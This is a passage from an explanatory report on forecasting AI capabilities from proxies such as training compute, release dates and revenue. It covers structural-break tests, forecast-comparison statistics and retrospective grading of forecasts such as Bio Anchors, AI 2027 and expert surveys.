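| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the combined score | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Compute predicted slightly better than date on the direct route and worse on the other two. The test favored compute because it used the later models' actual compute, whereas someone forecasting two years ahead would know the date but have to guess the compute.

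In a simpler test on all the models, not just the frontier ones, predictions from compute had an error of 10.2 points and predictions from release date had an error of 14.6. Developers release small and large models in the same month, and release date doesn't distinguish between them. Among frontier models, release date has an advantage because it reflects better methods as well as more compute. Compute may therefore be useful for ranking a mixed group of models but add little to a forecast of the next record.

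The evidence is thin because there were few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues also counted only pretraining compute, and they warn that reasoning models could invalidate their forecasts.

A forecaster can instead put both variables into one equation:

capability = a + b × log(compute) + c × date + error

If b stays clearly above zero, compute explains differences that the date does not. But b is hard to estimate because compute and the date rise together. If their correlation is 0.95, the standard error of b is 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Adding small recent models helps because they combine a late date with low compute, which weakens the correlation.

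### A break at a known date

A link can be real and still have changed. The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, checks for a break at a date chosen in advance. The forecaster fits one line to all the models and adds up the squared errors, then fits separate lines before and after the date and adds up theirs. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the formula:

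F = [(pooled squared error − split squared error) ÷ k] ÷ [split squared error ÷ (n − 2k)]

Here n is the number of models and k is the number of parameters in each line. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures how large the improvement is relative to the remaining error.

Take a hypothetical case with 12 models and two parameters, the constant and the slope. The pooled squared error is 46 and the split squared error is 20:

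F = (26 ÷ 2) ÷ (20 ÷ 8) = 5.2

If the link had not changed, F would exceed 4.46 only 5% of the time. A forecaster who had chosen the date in advance, such as the release date of the first reasoning model, could therefore conclude that the link had changed.

### A break at an unknown date

A forecaster who tests for a break after noticing a bend in the chart is in effect picking the split with the largest F. With at least three models on each side, there are seven possible splits, and by chance alone the largest of the seven F values will exceed the 5% critical value of 4.46 much more than 5% of the time.

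Richard Quandt proposed calculating F at every possible date and using the maximum. Donald Andrews later worked out how high that maximum has to be to indicate a break. The corrected table in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives a threshold of 11.72 for two parameters when the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data. Dividing by the number of parameters converts this to 5.86 on the F scale. The hypothetical result of 5.2 now falls short, although the data are the same. Requiring three models on each side leaves out 25% of the data at each end and lowers the threshold to 5.39, which is still above 5.2.

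These thresholds are rough with 12 models because Andrews derived them for large samples. In the known-date test, the large-sample threshold is 3.00 but the exact one for 12 models is 4.46, so the right threshold for an unknown date is probably well above 5.86. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) also finds that Andrews's values perform poorly when the explanatory variable is highly persistent, as compute is. It proposes a bootstrap, in which the researcher simulates many data sets with an unchanged link and errors like the observed ones, finds the maximum F in each, and sets the threshold at the level that only 5% of these maximums exceed.

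The forum user dprkay placed a jump at Claude Mythos Preview after METR had published its chart, so this jump needs the higher threshold. The change of slope that METR researchers placed at February 2026 in OpenAI's log-perplexity also needs it if they chose the month by looking at the curve.

A break search can produce a high F statistic even when the link changed gradually. Zivot simulated 200 observations in which the slope tripled halfway through, and the search correctly placed the break at observation 101, with an F of 374. In another simulation the slope drifted a little at every step, but the search still placed a break at observation 77, with an F of 113. Developers moved compute into reinforcement learning over many months, which is more like the drifting slope than the sudden change.

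According to Casini and Perron, a change in error variance can also severely distort the test. Public compute estimates became scarcer and less certain after 2024, about when reasoning models arrived, so recent models probably scatter more widely around any trend line. A forecaster should use a version of the test that lets the variance differ before and after the break.

### Several breaks

A test that allows only one break can miss a link that changes and then changes back. China's electricity use fell behind GDP in 2014 and 2015 and then grew quickly again. Wherever the break falls, at least one side of it mixes normal and abnormal years.

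The Bai–Perron method looks for several breaks at once. For each number of breaks, it finds the dates that give the lowest total squared error. Trying every combination of dates quickly becomes impractical. There are about 1.3 million ways to place three breaks among 200 observations, but only 20,100 possible segments. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) gives an algorithm that builds the best combination from these segments instead of fitting every combination from scratch.

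More breaks always improve the fit, so the forecaster also has to decide how many to accept. Casini and Perron recommend first testing for no breaks against any number up to a maximum, usually five. If that test finds a break, the forecaster adds breaks one at a time until the next one doesn't significantly improve the fit. With 12 models, two breaks leave about four models for each line, which is too few to estimate each slope confidently. The method is more useful for chip sales or revenue, which have many quarterly or monthly figures.

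### Monitoring new models as they arrive

Forecasters usually want to know whether the link still holds as new data arrive. If they repeat a Chow or Quandt–Andrews test after every release, each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The true figure is lower because successive tests share most of their data, but *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) shows that a forecaster who repeats such a test indefinitely is certain to find a break that doesn't exist.

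A CUSUM (cumulative sum) test tracks a running total of forecast errors. The forecaster fits a line relating the proxy to capability for the first few models, predicts the next model's capability and divides the error by its expected size. The forecaster then refits the line with that model included and repeats the process, adding each scaled error to the total. Positive and negative errors roughly cancel while the relationship is stable. After it changes, the total drifts away from zero, according to the manual for the statistics program Stata.

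The software company Estima gives the usual 5% limits for a series with J predictions in all:

limit after j predictions = ±0.948 × √J × (1 + 2j ÷ J)

With ten predictions, the limit rises from 3.6 after the first to 9.0 after the last. The total crosses the limit at the eighth model if every model beats its forecast by one standard error, and at the third if every model beats it by two. The test therefore detects a series of moderate forecast errors that would not stand out in any single result.

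These limits apply to a series whose length the forecaster fixed in advance. For monitoring that continues indefinitely, Chu and colleagues developed a CUSUM procedure and a related one that control the overall rate of false alarms. CUSUM mainly detects changes in level, according to Zivot, but a steeper slope should still show up when the proxy keeps rising, because later models would all land above their forecasts. According to Stata's manual, the version described here is better at finding breaks early in a sample, while a version based on errors from one line fitted to all the data is better at finding late ones. The second version is therefore the better choice for checking whether a link broke recently.

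### Whether capabilities have accelerated

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in trend in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. The study compared eight curves. One was a straight line, one was a line that could bend once at a date chosen by an algorithm, and one used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five accelerated continuously, from a curve that steepens very slowly to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

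A curve with more parameters can fit past data better and still forecast badly. The study therefore fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated. It chose six months in advance as the main forecasting distance. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which interpolated between records so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

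Fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts of the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. Long-range forecasts depend heavily on which fit is used, because the straight lines imply a faster but steady pace, while the curves imply that progress will keep speeding up.

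WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI says recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The acceleration may be confined to the kinds of task developers train for, or the test may have been too weak to detect acceleration there, since only about a year of the WeirdML data predates reasoning models. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, so the four provide little evidence about other work.

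The study plotted capability against time, so on its own it doesn't test compute as a proxy. But growth in training compute did not speed up to match, so the slope of ECI against compute must have risen. The cause can't be identified from the dates, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written reasoning within a few months of one another.

### Comparing two sets of forecasts

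Epoch AI checked how secure its rankings were by leaving out observations and seeing whether another curve took the lead. It describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a formal one in 1995. For each past forecast, the researcher subtracts one method's squared error from the other's:

d = (error of the date forecast)² − (error of the compute forecast)²

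The test statistic is the average of d divided by its standard error. A value above about 2 suggests that compute really forecasts better.

Suppose that eight forecasts give values of 5, 3, 7, −3, 5, 16, 3 and −9 for d. The average is 3.4 and the standard error is 2.6, and dividing the first by the second gives a statistic of only 1.3. Compute could have a mean squared error a third lower than the date's, at 7.1 against 10.5, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

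Overlapping forecasts weaken the evidence further. If a forecaster predicts one year ahead every quarter, one surprising model affects several forecasts. Eight such forecasts include only two that don't overlap with each other, and the standard error has to allow for this. The compute forecasts should also use the compute projections available when each forecast was made. Using the compute that developers eventually used tests the link between compute and capability, but it exaggerates how well anyone could have forecast capability from compute.

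The Diebold–Mariano test can miss a reversal because it uses the average of d. If compute's squared error is 6 lower than the date's in ten forecasts and 6 higher in the next ten, that average is zero and the test shows no difference. A 2010 test by Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi, designed for unstable conditions, calculates the statistic over a moving window of forecasts and takes the largest value. Choosing the maximum again requires a higher threshold, roughly 3 when the window covers 30% of the forecasts. Of the two tests, this one is better suited to AI, where a proxy may have worked until 2024 and then stopped. But each window needs enough forecasts to be informative, and few AI forecasters have made regular forecasts for long enough.

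### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A proxy can predict well for years and then fail when someone intervenes in a new way. For example, heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppressed those beats, to prevent deaths. In a randomised trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

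The irregular beats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for a valid one. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The demanding condition is that patients with the same surrogate value must do equally well with or without the treatment. In other words, the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect. For an AI proxy, this can be written as:

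capability = a + b × log(proxy) + c × (1 if the developer used the new method, 0 if not) + error

The criterion requires c to be zero. Reasoning training clearly fails it when the proxy is training compute. The extra training compute that Epoch AI thinks went into o1 predicts a gain of about 0.4 ECI points, roughly 3% of o1's 15.5-point lead over GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the index. The percentage is approximate because the indices differ and o1 also uses more compute per answer. Training a larger model on more data with the same methods comes much closer to meeting the criterion.

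A forecaster therefore has to say which changes a proxy is supposed to capture. Passing the test is also weaker evidence than failing it. With few models, the estimate of c may be close to zero only because it is too imprecise to show an effect. And because developers don't choose their methods at random, c may reflect better staff or data instead of the method.

### Controlled training runs

A developer can avoid these problems by training a family of models that share their methods and differ only in compute, as the Llama families roughly do. Suppose it trains four models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and each score has a random error of 2 ECI points. The standard error of the slope is then 0.9 points per tenfold increase in compute, which would easily distinguish a slope of 9 from one of 21, but not a slope of 6 from one of 7. Leaving out the largest model would save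 90% of the compute but require extrapolating further to the models that matter.

Repeating the experiment each year with current methods would help explain changes in the industry-wide trend. If that trend steepened while the slope in the experiment stayed the same, the likely reason would be better methods or an omitted input. If the slope in the experiment rose too, compute would have become more productive.

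A developer could test whether different kinds of compute reinforce each other by training a small and a large model and then giving each reasoning training. If the larger model gained more, a proxy that added weighted amounts of pretraining and post-training compute would be wrong. Leading developers probably run many experiments like this, but they rarely publish the results.

### Developers with restricted compute

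Outsiders can look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to a developer's methods changes how much compute it has. For example, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If compute drives capability, Chinese developers should have fallen further behind than they would have without the restrictions.

Distillation confounds the comparison. Suppose a restricted developer has a tenth of the leader's training compute and trails it by four months, the gap that Epoch AI reports between open-weight and closed models. At 14 ECI points a year, four months is about 5 points, which suggests a slope of 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. But if the developer trained its model on answers from the leader's model, some of its capability came from the leader's compute. Without those answers, it might have trailed by 9 points or more. The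 small gap would then reflect how well distillation works and provide little evidence about whether compute matters.

Restricted developers may also use more compute than outsiders realise, for example by renting chips abroad. And the restriction gives them more reason to look for efficient methods, so their methods can change as well as their compute.

A forecaster can reduce these problems by comparing the gap before and after each tightening of the rules, which removes any lasting difference between the companies. Cases where a restricted developer reaches a capability first are especially informative, because it could not have copied the capability from a stronger model. Construction delays could provide another test. If a faulty grid connection holds up one company's data centre for six months, its compute falls behind for reasons unrelated to its research, though the company may rent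 chips elsewhere.

### A procedure for monitoring a proxy

In the worked case, the difference between 4.46 and 5.86 comes from choosing the date after seeing the data. Forecasters can avoid this by writing down what they expect before new models are released. The record should name the target, the proxy, the data sources and their versions, the expected slope and its range, and the result that would count as failure.

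Suppose the slope fitted to past models is 21 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 2.5, and that models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 3 points. If compute grows 4.6-fold in a year, the expected gain is 14 points, with a 95% range of about 7 to 21 points once both sources of error are combined. If the slope halved, the expected gain would be 7 points, at the bottom of that range, so even a change this large would be barely detectable after a year.

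The expected gain must depend on how much compute actually grows. If compute only doubles, the same slope predicts a gain of 6 points, and a gain of that size would mean that the compute projection failed but the link held. The record should also list events that could change the link, such as a new training method or a law that limits the proxy. A break test at the date of such an event can use the lower threshold if the forecaster listed the event before seeing its effect.

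When a result falls outside the range, the forecaster should first check whether the measurement itself has changed. This involves downloading the whole series again, comparing old and new models on the same version of the score, and checking whether the compute estimates still count the same things. For example, METR's correction of March 2026 lowered the estimated horizons of the most affected models by the equivalent of more than a month of progress, if horizons double every four months. A forecaster who adjusted the link before checking for this would build the measurement error into later forecasts. If the result persists, the forecaster should then check it against other measures of capability.

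Once the forecaster has ruled out an instrument change, the response depends on the cause:

| What the forecaster finds | Likely failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind of compute yields what it did before, but the mix has changed | Composition shift | Re-weight the kinds of compute |
| The errors follow something the proxy leaves out, such as inference compute | Omitted input | Add the missing input |
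| New methods get more from the same compute | Efficiency change | Re-estimate the link on recent models, or add a factor for methods |
| Developers manage the figure itself | Targeting | Drop the proxy, or replace it with one they have less reason to manage |

A forecaster should test a repaired proxy on models not used in the repair, because with enough candidate inputs and weights, some combination will always fit a dozen past models. If the repaired proxy still predicts new models' capability no better than their release dates do, or if nobody publishes the missing input, the forecaster should drop the proxy and extrapolate capability directly. Otherwise, the forecaster should keep a separate dated record for the repaired version and still score earlier forecasts with the proxy as it stood when they were made.

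## How forecasts built on these proxies turned out

Several forecasters have published dated, numerical predictions that anyone can now check. A prediction can fail because the proxy grew faster or slower than expected, because the proxy's relationship to capability differed from what the forecaster assumed, or because the target was too vague to settle.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published the best-known forecast to use compute as its proxy. Her target was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person, and she asked when developers would have enough compute to train one. Nobody knew how much that would take, so she picked five guesses, the "biological anchors", and took a weighted average. One guess was that AGI would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. For any single guess, the date follows from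 the size of the gap and how quickly developers are closing it:

years to AGI = log(compute required ÷ compute used now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to allow for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

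In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander asks why even the later date now looks slow to him. He draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of compute, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They left out the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at 30% a year and Crox at 200% (a tripling).

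Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, which is a factor of 1.7 a year. She thought this pace was too fast for a general system, because many researchers had been optimising directly for a narrow test, so she used 30% a year, a halving time of 32 months. On a logarithmic scale, that adjustment explains about a third of the gap between her figure and Crox's. The rest is the difference between the study's rate and Crox's. Alexander attributes this difference to AlexNet being an easy task on which researchers had already made the simple improvements, while the most advanced models still had much more room to improve.

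Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Alexander also credits nostalgebraist with seeing that such a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, although nostalgebraist's criticism was mainly about the price of compute.

By a rough calculation, correcting these errors would move a forecast of 2053 to about 2036. In Crox's figures, training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and effective compute 10.7-fold. Epoch AI attributes about a third of past compute growth to longer training runs. Without that third, and with algorithms improving by 30% a year, effective compute grows only about threefold a year. A gap that takes 33 years to close at that rate takes under 16 at Crox's. About two-thirds of the difference comes from algorithms (an error in the link) and one-third from run length (an error in the proxy's path).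 The calculation assumes constant growth, which neither spending nor run length can sustain for that long. Crox's threefold yearly gain from algorithms is also uncertain, since MIRI put catch-up progress at 16 to 60 times a year.

None of this tests the anchors themselves, because nobody has yet built an AI that everyone accepts as AGI. Alexander calls a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, but he is comparing it with current opinion, which is divided. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasts therefore differ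 partly because forecasters define AGI differently.

### Predicting benchmark scores from release dates

Pimpale and colleagues backtested six forecasting methods and found that release dates mostly worked better than training compute. In February 2025 they also forecast future benchmark scores. They had to use release dates for this anyway, because developers no longer published the compute of most frontier models. They fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings of record-setting models over time, then an S-shaped curve from Elo to each benchmark. Future dates don't have to be predicted, so the only sources of error in this method are the link between dates and benchmark scores and the target itself.

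On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the paper forecasts that models in January 2026 will score 54% in a simple setup with a few tools and 87% with the best publicly known software around them. (Its introduction gives 55% and 85%.) When the paper was written, Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored about 33% in the simple setup and 62% in the best public one. A forecaster who didn't say which setup counted could have claimed success with almost any result between the two predictions.

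Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* grades another set of forecasts on the same benchmarks, from 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey around the end of 2024. Most of those with AI experience had five years of it or less, and half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

| Benchmark | Best score, end of 2024 | Forecast from release dates | Median survey forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
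|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend line fitted to release dates predicted about as well as the crowd on the first two benchmarks and much worse on RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast that models would reach 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that the actual date was likely to fall inside it. They had also noted that their forecast might be too low because little work had gone into getting good RE-Bench results from models. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks.

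SWE-bench Verified was the exception, because both forecasts were too high. In fitting their curve, Pimpale and colleagues assumed that a good enough model could score 100%, but some problems are faulty. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% are faulty and doubts that this held scores down to 80%. But it also found that all the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, about as many as a single model would have had to solve to reach the forecast. If more problems are faulty than those estimates suggest, it may have been impossible for any model to reach 87% legitimately, and faults in the benchmark would explain part of the miss.

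### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development up to the end of 2027 that includes many numerical predictions. In early 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It converted each result into a pace, where 100% means that events kept to the scenario's schedule. Overall, the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

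The accuracy of individual forecasts varied a lot. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score rose to only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Compute mostly grew as expected, but the group's best guess, with very wide uncertainty, was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's.

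The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which forecast is used. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the group's own model, but at 66% of the pace on the graph it originally published, which contained an error. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario overstates what agents can do in real work, whichever forecast is used. The speed-up of AI research scored worst, largely because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level. One of the graders explained in the discussion on Second Thoughts that the low score is weaker evidence of how quickly the speed-up was growing.

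The overall figure also depends on the weight given to each prediction. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, and weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average by category because most of its uncertainty is about how much capability a given amount of compute brings. This is reasonable because a forecaster could get every compute prediction right and still be wrong about what the models can do.

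Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a newer estimate from the group's August update that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. But revenue has been much higher than the scenario predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd reports that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that time.

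The forecasters may have expected a pace below 100%, so such a pace doesn't by itself show that they were too optimistic. Todd describes the scenario as the authors' most likely single path, which came earlier than their median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, says the timeline was close to the lead author's median when they started writing. If their median had moved later by the time they published, they should have expected events to lag behind the scenario.

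The group used the 65% figure to extend the rest of the schedule. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At the slower pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. But the events of 2027 depend on AI automating AI research, and results from 2025 are little evidence of how strong that effect will be.

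### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) for numerical forecasts. The panellists don't have to use any particular proxy, so their results show how accurate informed judgement is without a fixed formula.

In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

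That result is less decisive than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them (33%), and the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%, which just includes the 14% forecast. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, so the outcome may depend on which set of problems is used, though both scores are above the forecast.

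Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, also underestimated progress on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions covered several kinds of risk as well as AI.

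One possible reason for the underestimates is that the experts expected progress to follow an older, slower trend. Their forecast for METR's 80% time horizon fits this explanation. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, would give almost exactly that result, though the experts may not have calculated their answers this way. The more recent pace of one doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours. On 8 May, nearly eight months before the deadline, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

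Todd describes a similar error in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new. He expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 40% a year earlier and 94% by September 2026.

### Revenue and other real-world measures

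Forecasts in the AI Digest survey missed most clearly on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that one respondent's answers were also much too low on revenue, and somewhat too high on benchmarks.

The forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated figure for current revenue. It used $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure, while revenue grew 4.8-fold from the correct one. The outdated baseline and the underestimate of growth therefore contributed about equally to the error. Epoch AI gives more weight to the underestimate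 of growth, because many respondents wrote that they were extrapolating a doubling or tripling each year.

The survey tested whether people could predict revenue, which leaves open whether revenue is a good guide to capability. The AI Futures Project does use revenue to forecast a capability, but the automated coder it forecasts has not arrived. There appears to be no graded forecast that uses revenue to predict a measured capability. Forecasts of training data have a similar gap, since the failed projection that high-quality text would run out before 2026 was about the supply of text, not what models could do.

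Some of the survey's questions failed because they defined the target as a rise in OpenAI's official risk ratings for its models. Respondents gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise to "high", and it did. The question about persuasion was never resolved, because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

### Which proxy did best

Forecast errors in percentage points and in dollars are hard to compare, but both can be converted into time. If revenue grew at a constant percentage rate during 2025 and test scores rose steadily along an S-curve, each forecast level corresponds to a date when AI reached it or would have reached it. The error is the gap between that date and the date the forecast was for.

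| Forecast | Error |
|---|---|
| Cybench, from release dates | 5 months too slow |
| RE-Bench, from release dates | 9 months too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified, from release dates | 11 months too fast |
| Combined revenue, survey median | 5 months too slow |
| Effective compute after five years, at the rates reconstructed for Cotra | 2 years 8 months too slow |

In these terms, the revenue forecast was no worse than the best benchmark forecast, though it was off by a factor of nearly two. The SWE-bench figure is the least reliable because it assumes steady progress, and a limit on possible scores would make that assumption false. No proxy clearly did best over one year.

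Cotra's forecast is the only one here with a detailed five-year record. She and Davidson predicted spending and the price of compute well, which suggests that forecasters can project some of the physical inputs several years ahead. But the forecast growth in effective compute, which was supposed to track capability, was far too slow. Nobody made a comparable five-year forecast from dates alone, so we can't tell whether a simple trend line would have done better. A trend line fitted before reasoning models appeared would also have been far too low.

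In most of Pimpale and colleagues' backtest, forecasts based on release dates were at least as accurate as those based on compute, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same benchmarks in a forecast of future results. The missing compute figures would make that comparison difficult now.

There are far fewer independent outcomes than graded predictions. Pimpale and colleagues, the survey and *AI 2027* all made forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, and a single unusual benchmark could have made all three too high. A handful of models set most of the other records in 2025, and Epoch AI notes that scores on several of the benchmarks rise together. The graders also overlap, since the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and helped write the analysis of the survey.

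Without the repeats, about three separate findings remain: effective compute grew faster than Cotra had assumed, benchmark trends steepened after reasoning models arrived, and AI revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025. The last two are connected, because better models attracted customers. These are far too few findings for formal tests that compare forecasting methods.
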